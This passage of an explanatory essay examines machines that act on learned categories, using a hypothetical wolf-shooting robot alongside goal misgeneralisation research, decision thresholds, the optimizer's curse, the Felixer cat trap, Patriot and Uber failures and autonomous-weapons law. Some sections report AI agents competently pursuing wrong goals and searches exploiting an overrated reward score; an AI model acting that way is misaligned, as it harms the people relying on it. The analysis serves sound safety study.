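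If no dog on the farm ever stands on snow, the unlabelled pictures can't be used to separate snow from anatomy. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* examines methods of this kind, which train several different classifiers and then choose between them. OOD means "out of distribution", or outside the situations covered in training. The study found that the best learning algorithm depended on the unlabelled data, and that using the second-best could cut accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Training more classifiers did not solve the problem.

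In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied ACE to an agent playing the video game in which agents learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. The agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored, without reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places. From this, ACE produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one picture representing each function and chose the coin. The agent then trained on that reward function before the final test on 50,000 levels.

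| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

A single answer from a person clearly helped, but the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper doesn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it isn't clear how many misses came from a wrong goal and how many from difficult levels. The paper only outlines the algorithm, which was proprietary at the time. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in training, and ACE would be most useful when the makers can't do that.

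Letting an armed robot maximise the average of two rewards is risky. If shooting a hybrid is worth 10 points on one reading of "wolf" and −5 on the other, the average is 2.5 and the robot fires. Its makers might prefer it to fire only when the reward is positive on every reading.

### Value generalisation and its critics

In 2026 Armstrong broadened the idea into what he calls value generalisation. A system would detect when a case is new in a way that affects its goals, identify the relevant concepts, and then either extend them or ask a person a well-chosen question. He considers this harder than revising a scientific theory. Biologists could abandon the idea of a vital force once it stopped explaining anything, but a robot can't abandon the concept of "animals the farmer wants to protect". No observation will show whether it has extended that concept correctly.

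Some critics think AI systems may already have this ability. Large language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, and these critics argue that the models learn human values from it, including people's hesitation over cases that no society has faced. In their view, the danger would come from later training that rewards success at tasks. Armstrong replies that a system may be able to predict what people would want without pursuing it, so he wants to build the ability into the system's goals.

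Critics also ask how anyone would verify that a system had extended its values correctly. Armstrong answers that a good theory of generalisation would let people test this and partly prove it. This answer is weak for now, because his research programme is still looking for such a theory. He accepts that the work would probably make AI systems more capable in general, and argues for doing it early, while they are still weak. He also concedes that a model trained on enough wolves and dogs in every setting could pass the husky test without extrapolating anything, so a good score would be poor evidence that a model can extrapolate.

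### Whose fault is the missing summer wolf?

Distinguishing the three objectives suggests that the makers can always tell a badly written objective from a badly learned one. They can in the coin game, because the agent got its reward for reaching the coin wherever it was. The reward function was therefore still correct when the coin moved, and the fault lay in what the agent had learned.

When a robot learns from labelled photographs, it is harder to tell whether the instruction or the learning is at fault. Suppose all the wolves in the training photographs have winter coats, and in July the robot lets a thin, short-haired wolf through to the lambs. The learning seems to be at fault, because every label was correct and a rule based on the skull and legs would have fitted them all. But the specification was also incomplete, because the photographs were the makers' only formal statement of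 what a wolf is, and none showed a wolf in summer. Unlike a reward function, which can score situations that never came up in training, a set of labelled photographs gives answers only for the photographs in it.

A learned reward can involve both kinds of fault at once. If a program learns value instead of reward from the farmer's choices, it has learned the wrong thing from honest answers. The makers then use its output to train the robot, which gives the robot a faulty specification. The resulting behaviour is not enough to identify the source of the error. The agent that kept collecting useless keys treated a means as an end under a correct reward, much as the agent on the ladder did under a faulty one.

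Armstrong sees faulty specification and faulty learning as versions of one problem, in which the designers fail to convey what they mean. That seems right for the photographs but is less convincing for the coin game, where the designers had written down exactly what they meant.

The makers would do better to ask how the people who labelled the photographs would label the new case. The labellers would readily call the summer wolf a wolf, so adding summer photographs is a sensible repair. But they would disagree about the hybrid, and adding photographs of hybrids would only reproduce their disagreement until the farmer or the law decides which animals the robot may shoot.

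## Why is acting on a mistaken category worse than mislabelling it?

The harm a wrong label does depends on what the machine does with it, so its makers can't choose a firing threshold just by counting wrong labels.

### When should the robot fire?

Let p be the probability that the animal in front of the robot is a wolf. Killing a dog costs D, sparing a wolf costs W, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the robot fires, its average cost over many such cases is (1 − p)D, because it kills a dog with probability 1 − p. If it holds fire, its average cost is pW. Firing is the cheaper choice when

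(1 − p)D < pW

which rearranges to

p > D/(D + W)

Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If the farmer considers killing a neighbour's dog 99 times as bad as letting a wolf past, the threshold is 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99, and the robot would have spared a husky that scored 0.94. A labelling program usually treats both errors as equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

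The threshold therefore depends on the action. If the robot had a siren instead of a rifle, frightening a dog might be a ninth as bad as ignoring a wolf, and the threshold would be 10%. The robot should then sound the siren at many animals that are probably dogs. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

Elkan also warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. If the makers count a spared wolf as a loss of W and a shot wolf as a gain of W, they count the same lambs twice, and the threshold falls to 99/101, or about 98%. The rule assumes that shooting a wolf is better than sparing it. If the law protects the pack and the penalty exceeds the value of the lambs, the robot should never fire, even if the animal is certainly a wolf.

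*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that the threshold is optimal only for a calibrated classifier, one whose scores are true probabilities. The makers must also correct the scores for the farm's base rate of wolves, using a general formula that Elkan proves. Suppose half the training animals were wolves but only 1 in 100 on the farm is. A score of 0.94 then means a probability of about 14% that the animal is a wolf, and the robot would need a score of about 0.9999 to reach the 99% threshold.

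### Most labels right, most shots wrong

Suppose 1,000 animals pass the robot, and 10 of them are wolves. The robot detects 95% of wolves and mistakes 2% of dogs for wolves, and it fires whenever it labels an animal a wolf. On average it shoots 9.5 wolves and 19.8 dogs, so about two shots in three hit a dog. With 500 wolves among the 1,000 animals, the same classifier gives very different results:

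| | 10 wolves, 990 dogs | 500 wolves, 500 dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves shot | 9.5 | 475 |
| Dogs shot | 19.8 | 10 |
| Share of shots that hit a dog | 68% | 2% |
| Share of labels that are correct | 98.0% | 96.5% |

The robot labels more animals correctly in the first setting, even though most of its shots there are mistakes. A program that called every animal a dog would label even more of them correctly (99%) and shoot nothing.

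Neither setting meets the farmer's standard that 99% of shots hit a wolf. Even with 500 wolves, only about 98% do. Killing the ten dogs is as bad for the farmer as sparing 990 wolves, so he would lose less by leaving the robot in the barn. To reach 99% with only 10 wolves, the robot could mistake no more than about one dog in 10,300 for a wolf.

### A shot is final

The firing rule treats each encounter as a single decision, but the robot can often wait. If it holds fire, it can still shoot a minute later, but it cannot undo killing a dog.

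Suppose the probability that the animal is a wolf is 99.5%, just above the threshold. Firing has an average loss of 0.005 × 99W, or about 0.5W. Now suppose that in another minute the animal will be close enough to identify with certainty, but that if it is a wolf, there is a 5% risk it will reach the flock first. Waiting has an average loss of 0.995 × 0.05W, or about 0.05W, a tenth of the loss from firing. A robot that followed the simple rule of firing above the threshold would therefore shoot too early.

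Repeated attempts can correct some errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided language models' errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which differs between them. When they averaged several answers to the same question, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because usually nobody can reset the situation and try again.

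The robot could average its scores over many camera frames before firing. That would help with a blurred frame or a passing shadow. But if every frame shows the same husky on the same snow, the average will still come out as "wolf".

### The same mistake on every farm

Suppose the makers train one classifier and copy it into every robot they sell. A farmer might buy two robots and let them fire only when both label the animal a wolf. If each robot mistook 2% of dogs for wolves, and their mistakes were independent, together they would shoot only 0.04% of dogs. But two identical robots with the same view of the dog would make the same mistakes, so they would still shoot 2%. Snow can also cover a whole region overnight, and robots that treat snow as a sign of a wolf could then kill huskies on hundreds of farms before anyone had examined the first carcass.

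Buying the second robot from a rival might not help if both makers used the same photographs. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested this kind of overlap on datasets from fairness research. Systems that shared training data were reliably more likely to give the same people bad outcomes. Results were mixed for systems adapted from the same large pre-trained model.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. Similar caution applies to the robots, because copying a classifier doesn't in itself raise the average number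 of dogs each robot shoots, and it lets the makers repair every robot with one update. The danger is that the errors cluster and a second robot no longer works as a check.

### What a dead animal can't show

A system that acts can also destroy the evidence that would have corrected it. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe this as the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. In a standard example, a judge denies someone bail, and nobody can then observe what that person would have done if released.

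If the robot kills a dog, anyone who examines the carcass can label it correctly. But the farmer's intended category is wolves that threaten the flock, and examining a dead wolf can't show whether it would have attacked the sheep or walked past.

Feedback from the robot's mistakes can also push it towards shooting more. A wolf that it wrongly spares may kill a lamb, which the farmer will notice. If nobody inspects the animals it shoots and the makers retrain it on its own log, a husky shot by mistake goes into the training data as a wolf.

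Researchers have partial remedies. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes one that compares people who decide similar cases differently. For example, a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would detain. This wouldn't work with identical robots, because they would all make the same decision. The paper itself is about predicting neurological outcomes, and for uncertain cases it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened under a different decision. A shepherd could make similar guesses about wolves, but nobody could check them.

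### Searching for the highest score

A robot that roams the valley and pursues the animal with the highest wolf score is more likely to come across a dog it mistakes for a wolf than a robot fixed at a gate, which judges only the animals that walk up to it. Suppose the valley has 200 dogs and no wolves, and the robot has an independent 2% chance of mistaking each dog for a wolf. If it checks them all, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a wolf is 98%.

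Decision theorists call the general effect the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the best-looking of several options, its score is probably too high, because overestimated options are more likely to come out on top. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement, when the scores come from fresh data, as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows with the number of options, from about 1.54 for 10 options to about 2.51 for 100. If the spread is 10 points and half the variance is error, the winner's score is too high by 7.7 points on average among 10 options, and by 12.5 among 100.

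The winner can also be a bad choice. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a text generator has three possible answers. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6, and an imperfect scoring program rates them 0.62 and 0.48, in the right order. The third answer appears only 2% of the time and has the lowest quality, 0.4, but the highest score, 0.64. If the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average quality works out like this:

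| Answers generated | Average true quality of the answer kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

A short search helps because it usually finds the best answer, but a long one nearly always finds the rare answer that the scoring program overrates. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Gao and colleagues studied this rise and fall in answer quality in 2023 in systems trained on learned rewards.

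An imperfect score doesn't always lead to this decline. The same paper points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a longer search does no harm. More generally, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the result depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme differences in real quality. If extreme errors are rare enough, harder selection keeps helping. The snow error is the harmful kind because it can give a husky on snow a higher score than a real wolf on grass. A roaming robot might learn to patrol the snowy path where the neighbour walks his dogs, because scores are highest there.

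### Is competent failure worse than random failure?

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous than a capability failure. A capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one only risks accidents. They cite theoretical work for this claim but did not measure it. Shah and colleagues did measure one case, in which the agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres scored far below an agent moving at random.

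That result depended on the penalty for each wrong sphere. CoinRun had no penalties, so an agent that skilfully ran past the coin scored zero, the same as one that got stuck at the start. Competence makes a failure worse only if some outcome is much worse than doing nothing and the wrong goal leads towards it. Both conditions hold for an armed robot that mistakes a husky for a wolf. It would aim at the dog, whereas a robot that fired in random directions on an open hillside would probably miss.

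Random fire is much more dangerous in a crowd. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that technicians had just repaired the gun when it swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. The inquiry blamed a mechanical failure and cleared the software, so the deaths were not caused by the gun misclassifying the soldiers.

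The Lohatla gun also shows that identical machines can share a mechanical fault as easily as a mistaken category. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of that type, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. The army took the guns out of service while the inquiry continued. A competent failure may go on longer, because a robot that shoots dogs without malfunctioning and logs them as wolves can look successful for a whole season.

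Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI may more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave language models each task at least 30 times and found that a larger share of the error came from variance when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

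Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that the measure gives a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine a score of 1, meaning completely inconsistent, because its only error departs from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Researchers from Hägele's team, replying to a critical post titled *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, conceded that "coherence" was too broad a word for what they had measured, but defended the finding about longer tasks.

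They measure how consistent errors are, but an inconsistent error can still kill. They also chose tasks with clear, correct targets, and expect most error to be consistent when designers specify the goal badly, for example by ordering a robot to shoot every large canine without a collar.

### Compared with what?

The firing rule compares shooting with holding fire, but a farmer without a robot might lay poison bait, which does not classify animals at all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that bait would kill nine of the ten wolves and 40 dogs. The robot kills 9.5 wolves and 19.8 dogs. With D at 99 times W, the total costs are:

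| Method | Cost of dead dogs and spared wolves |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10W |
| Robot | About 1,961W |
| Poison bait | 3,961W |

The case for tolerating the robot's errors depends on what the farmer would do without it. If he would use bait, the robot halves the damage, and banning it for shooting dogs would kill more of them. If he would do nothing, the robot does great harm. The case also depends on whether he could use something safer than both the robot and bait, such as a fence or the siren. Elkan's warning about baselines applies here, because a seller could make the robot look good by comparing it only with bait.

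## How have real machines that act on a category performed?

The closest real counterpart to the farmer's robot is the Felixer, an Australian device that poisons feral cats. It is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track or fence. When an animal that fits its rule for cats walks past, the device squirts a sticky gel containing sodium fluoroacetate, usually called 1080, onto the animal's flank, without a person approving the shot. A cat swallows the poison when it licks its fur clean. Feral cats have contributed to most of Australia's 30 or so mammal extinctions since European settlement, so conservationists have good reason to want such a machine. Researchers have published several field trials of it.

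### A rule made of beams

Older Felixer models have a camera and four lidar sensors, which measure distance with a laser. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* how the readings lead to a shot. An animal has to cross two "activation" beams at the same moment and at about the same distance from the box. It must not touch a top beam, which rules out tall animals. It also must not block a bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would, which rules out animals with low bellies. The software then compares the animal's speed with the average for cats and foxes.

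Engineers wrote this rule by hand, so the machine learned nothing from examples. The rule still relies on proxy features, because size, leg length and gait correlate with being a cat in the places the designers had in mind but do not make an animal a cat. The rule also cannot tell a feral cat from a pet, so owners have to fit their pets with Bluetooth tags that stop the device from firing.

Early tests of the Felixer grooming trap on the Australian mainland went well. Read, Bowden and colleagues found in *Target specificity of the felixer grooming 'trap'* that its sensors correctly targeted every fox and 82% of feral cats. The sensors targeted no people, possums, bilbies or western quolls, but sometimes targeted large kangaroos and poultry. Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) reported in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* that other animals, people and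 vehicles passed the devices 1,024 times during a six-week trial in South Australia, and the devices fired at none of them.

### Quolls and devils

Tasmania has native carnivores about the size of a cat, and Rickards and colleagues tested the device there before anyone used it with poison. They ran it at nine field sites and two wildlife parks in a photo-only mode, which records what it would have fired at, and added data from a reserve in New South Wales. They were particularly worried about quolls, spotted marsupials that resemble cats in size and shape.

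The device targeted only one of 507 passes by spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 by eastern quolls. But it targeted 23.10% of 528 passes by Tasmanian devils, or about 122, and only 48.11% of passes by cats. At those rates, it would fire at devils more often than at cats wherever devils pass it more than about twice as often as cats do.

The photographs suggest why. A spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat but has shorter legs, so its body probably blocks the bottom beam. Most of the quolls were also running, while the cats were usually walking. Devils are close enough to cats in shape, size and gait to satisfy the rule. The researchers had looked for risk among the animals that they thought most resembled cats. But the device uses only what its beams can measure, so how alike two animals look to a person is a poor guide to whether a machine will confuse them.

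Moving the Felixer to Tasmania was a distribution shift, and it caused errors even though the device had never been trained. The same thing happened elsewhere. Reardon-Smith (2025), an anthropologist who spent time with the rangers, explains in *The bush turkey among the cats* that the makers first designed the device for the desert. Once people took it to wetter, greener places, it fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs.

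### What a specificity of 99.93% leaves out

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes the most comprehensive field trial, which ran up to nine devices over 30 months in the desert of Sturt National Park, New South Wales. It reports a specificity of 99.93%, meaning that the devices almost never fired when something other than a cat or fox went past. Of 17,425 recorded events, 11 led to a shot at the wrong target: eight red kangaroos, a euro (another kind of kangaroo), a bilby and a tumbleweed in a dust storm.

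That percentage depends heavily on what passed the devices. The events include 2,389 vehicles, 5,519 small rodents and 3,527 photographs with no obvious animal in them, and a rule that looks for cat-sized bodies will rarely mistake a rodent or a vehicle for a cat. Kangaroos were harder to distinguish, and the devices fired at nine that were moving slowly on all fours, which triggered both side sensors. The percentage also doesn't cover devils, because the park has none. The share of shots that hit the right animal, 293 out of 304 or about 96%, is more informative for someone deciding whether to arm the machine.

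The devices achieved this partly by shooting at only 292 of 1,144 passing cats, about a quarter. Some cats resembled other animals in size or speed, and others were moving too fast or at too sharp an angle for the gel to land reliably. For the first two years the park authorities also allowed only the "conservative" setting, which is stricter than the "standard" one.

John Read, whose company develops the Felixer, is an author on all four of these studies. A trial in a Western Australian forest is a useful check because he was not on the team. In *Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest*, Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues (2023) found much the same trade-off between the two settings.

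| Trial | Version and setting | Cat passes targeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues, mainland | Early sensor rule | 82% | A few large kangaroos and poultry |
| Rickards and colleagues, Tasmania | Sensor rule, almost all on a less strict setting | 48.11% | 23.10% of devil passes |
| Wayne and colleagues, forest | Sensor rule, conservative | 31% | 0.02% of detections |
| Wayne and colleagues, forest | Sensor rule, standard | 42% | 0.7% of detections |
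| Pedler and colleagues, desert | Sensor rule, conservative | 20–23% | 0.41% of kangaroo passes |
| Pedler and colleagues, desert | Sensor rule, standard | 40–43% | 2.25% of kangaroo passes |
| Pedler and colleagues, desert | AI camera | 43.9% | None |

Pedler and colleagues think the rate probably fell from 82% because the makers had changed the software to hold fire more often. They think the earlier trials would have had similarly low rates with the newer version. The fall therefore does not mean that the device got worse at recognising cats.

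A low hit rate per pass also matters less if the same cat keeps coming back. In the forest, devices on the standard setting eventually shot every cat that the researchers estimated had walked past one. If each pass carried an independent 42% chance of a shot, the device would hit 93% of cats that passed five times. But on the same assumption, at 23.10% per pass, it would also hit 73% of devils that passed five times. In the wild part of the Tasmanian trial, however, Rickards and colleagues recognised 38 devils by their markings and saw only two of them more than once.

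### From a hit to a death

A wrong shot from a Felixer often would not kill the animal it hits, whereas a shot from the farmer's rifle would probably kill the husky. Each Felixer cartridge holds 8 mg of poison. The median lethal dose for Tasmanian devils, which kills half the animals that receive it, is 4.2 mg per kilogram of body weight. One cartridge holds that dose only for a devil of about 1.9 kg or less, and devils that have left their mothers weigh more than that. An 8 kg adult would have to swallow the gel from more than four cartridges to receive it.

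This protects devils only partly, because some animals die from less than the median lethal dose. A smaller dose can still cause seizures and loss of coordination for several hours, during which a devil might wander onto a road or be unable to defend itself. The species is endangered because of a contagious facial cancer, so Rickards and colleagues consider the error rate a serious concern. They also point out that nobody knows how much of the gel a devil would lick off.

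The protection varies with the animal and the place. Many Australian species evolved alongside plants that contain 1080 and can tolerate a lot of it. In the Western Australian forest, an average adult of any species the device mistook for a cat would have to swallow more than seven doses to get a lethal amount. Mistakenly firing at a kangaroo is far more dangerous in Tasmania. The eastern grey kangaroo there has a median lethal dose of only 0.29 mg per kilogram, so a single cartridge could deliver that dose to a 27 kg animal.

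At Sturt, Felixers fired at cats wearing satellite collars on nine occasions, and six of the cats died. Mechanical or software faults explained two of the three survivals. In 18 other cases, staff had not loaded enough cartridges, so the device made a loud noise and released nothing. One collared cat exposed to the noise lived for at least another nine months and came close to other Felixers, but none of them photographed it again, so a failed shot can apparently teach the target to avoid the machine.

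### The version with an AI camera

Newer Felixers combine the lidar sensors with a camera whose software learned to recognise cats from labelled pictures. The most detailed field figures for this version, from the later part of the Sturt trial, are encouraging but limited. In 601 trap nights (a trap night is one device available for one night), the new model fired at 43.9% of 123 passing cats and at nothing else.

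Neither figure shows a clear improvement. The older sensors had fired at 40–43% of cats on their standard setting. They had made only 11 wrong shots in 4,723 trap nights, a rate that would produce one or two in 601 nights. If wrong shots come at random, an old device would have had about a one in four chance of making none in that time. The new camera may well be safer, but this trial was too short to show it, and it took place in a desert without the animals that had caused most of the trouble.

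Other reports contain less detail. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy (AWC), which helped develop the camera, puts its rate of wrong detections at "almost zero" but gives no figures. The Invasive Species Council, which campaigns for wider use of the device, reports that Felixers with AI cameras in South Australia fired at only 3 of 11 cats in their first month. For the others, either the AI's confidence was too low or the gel would have missed. Page, in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*, reports that cat activity fell during a trial of the AI version in Western Australia in 2025 and 2026, but scientists are still analysing the data. The NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub's *Evaluating the effectiveness of Felixer™ devices to control feral cats and foxes* (2025) says that rigorous field evidence from a range of habitats is still needed before widespread adoption.

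One practical advantage of a learned rule is that people can retrain it for a new place. Reardon-Smith found that rangers have to do this at each new site, usually by running the device without poison for several months until it stops confusing local animals with cats. One national parks employee told her that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

The rangers also adapt the site to the machine. In a Queensland rainforest, Reardon-Smith watched a ranger scrape the earth with a shovel until he was satisfied it was perfectly level. At Sturt, the device that fired at the bilby faced ground that staff had recently dragged flat to look for cat tracks. The flattening may have changed the height at which the beams crossed the animal, although one shot is too little evidence to be sure.

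### Two weeks without poison

Australia's pesticides regulator, the APVMA (2023), registered the poison cartridge in February 2023 for the "targeted and automated control of feral cats". States can add their own restrictions. According to Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*, Victoria requires public land managers to apply for a permit and allows the cartridges only on specified Crown land.

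Before loading poison, users have to run the device in photo-only mode at the site for at least two weeks. *Feral cat management tool*, an online guide for land managers, tells them not to arm it if it wrongly targets more than 0.5% of other animals in that time. They also need training and authorisation, and have to warn neighbours and put up signs.

This is a much better test than a score on held-back photographs, because it uses the animals, ground and light that will be present when the device is armed. It would almost certainly catch a problem as large as the one in Tasmania. A device that targets devils on 23% of their passes has about a 1 in 200 chance of targeting none in 20 passes.

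However, two weeks is too short to detect small error rates. Each device at Sturt recorded fewer than four events a night on average, including vehicles and mice, or about 53 in two weeks. A device that wrongly targeted 2% of passing animals, four times the limit, would make no mistakes in 53 passes about a third of the time. Testers would need about 600 passes without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.5%. The guide is also unclear about whether the limit applies to each species or to all of them together. At Sturt, the overall rate was far below 0.5%, but on the standard setting the rate for kangaroos was more than four times the limit.

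Even so, the Felixer compares well with poison baiting, the usual alternative. Pedler and colleagues cite a study in Queensland in which cats ate only 3.1% of the baits laid for them, while seven non-target mammals and four non-target bird species ate enough for a lethal dose. At Sturt, birds carried off 57.5% of the baits meant for foxes and wild dogs, which took none. The devices cost about as much per cat as a professional shooter, although that figure is based on cats fired at, not cats killed.

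The machines' effect on cat numbers is less certain. Cameras at Sturt recorded 19.1 cats per 100 nights where the devices were operating and 45.7 in a neighbouring area without cat control, but the study had only one area of each kind. In the Western Australian forest, only one of four sites had a significant fall in detections compared with an untreated site, perhaps because new cats moved in quickly.

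### When a person stands between the label and the action

People check a Felixer before they arm it and review its photographs afterwards. Machines that could hurt people usually have someone who can intervene at the moment of action, but that person may lack the time, information or control to stop a mistake.

In March 2003, during the first week of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software recognised such missiles by their flight profile, using very broad criteria that covered many kinds of missile from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft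 also did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment had broken down.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to approve the shot. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little independent information because some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

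A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were nine missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The low base rate of real targets was therefore a problem for the Patriot, as it would be for the farmer's robot, which would shoot mostly dogs. The task force recommended giving the operators more control.

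Waiting would have been better in the Patriot's case, but a self-driving car can kill someone if it waits. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between labels, including "bicycle", but never classified her as a pedestrian. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

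Each time the software changed her label, it also erased the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, by which time the car could not stop. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden reactions to false alarms.

The human check was a safety operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for failing to properly assess the risks, supervise its operators or guard against their tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It later changed the software to keep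 an object's recorded path when its label changes, which is useful because a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is.

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding an empty bag of crisps. The system, made by Omnilert, analyses pictures from school security cameras and sends images of possible weapons to people for review. Armed police arrived in several cars, made Allen kneel at gunpoint, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

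According to the school authorities, security staff reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for help. Both Omnilert and the school district's superintendent said the system had worked as intended. That is reasonable only if the system is taken to end with the alert. What happened to the student also depended on the principal, the telephone call and the officers, and no step required anyone to confirm that the alert was still active before sending armed police.

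In all three failures, the way the person's role was set up contributed as much as the person did. The Patriot crew were supposed to check the machine's label but depended mostly on the machine for their information. The Uber operator could see the road but had spent many uneventful hours with little to do. In Baltimore, someone made the correct decision, but it could not stop the response. A farmer who had to approve each shot on a phone would have much the same problem as the Patriot crew, because the phone would show the robot's own picture of a husky on snow, with the words "wolf, 0.94" above it.

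### Rules for weapons that choose their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user may not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when. By this definition, the farmer's robot would be an autonomous weapon if an army used it against people, and its target profile would be the rule its classifier learned.

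The laws of war already apply to such weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it considers itself bound by the basic duty to distinguish.

That duty depends on facts that a camera may be unable to detect. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. A picture of a man with a rifle does not show whether he is a combatant, a farmer guarding sheep or a soldier about to surrender. The category resembles "wolves that threaten the flock" more than "wolves", because it depends on what someone is doing and intends to do.

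In 2021 the ICRC called for new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants governments to ban those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends restricting the types of target, how long and over what area a weapon operates, and its use where civilians are present. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

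The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each target, but the weapons must undergo realistic testing, and many need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Systems that defend against sudden attacks under human supervision, such as the Patriot, can be exempt from these approvals.

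Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mainly under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. A group of government experts has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, and a review conference is due to consider its work in November 2026. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution encouraging progress towards negotiations, with the United States and Russia among those against. As of October 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

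Supporters of these weapons argue that they could make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has pointed out that a machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot. It also doesn't act out of anger or revenge. Some threats, such as incoming missiles, leave too little time for a person to assess each one. On this view, the weapons should be compared with human soldiers, who also make many mistakes, much as the Felixer should be compared with poison bait.

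Opponents reply that nobody has shown that a machine can apply the distinction reliably in a real war. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might not be fair to hold anyone responsible for the deaths such a machine caused. The ICRC objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software.

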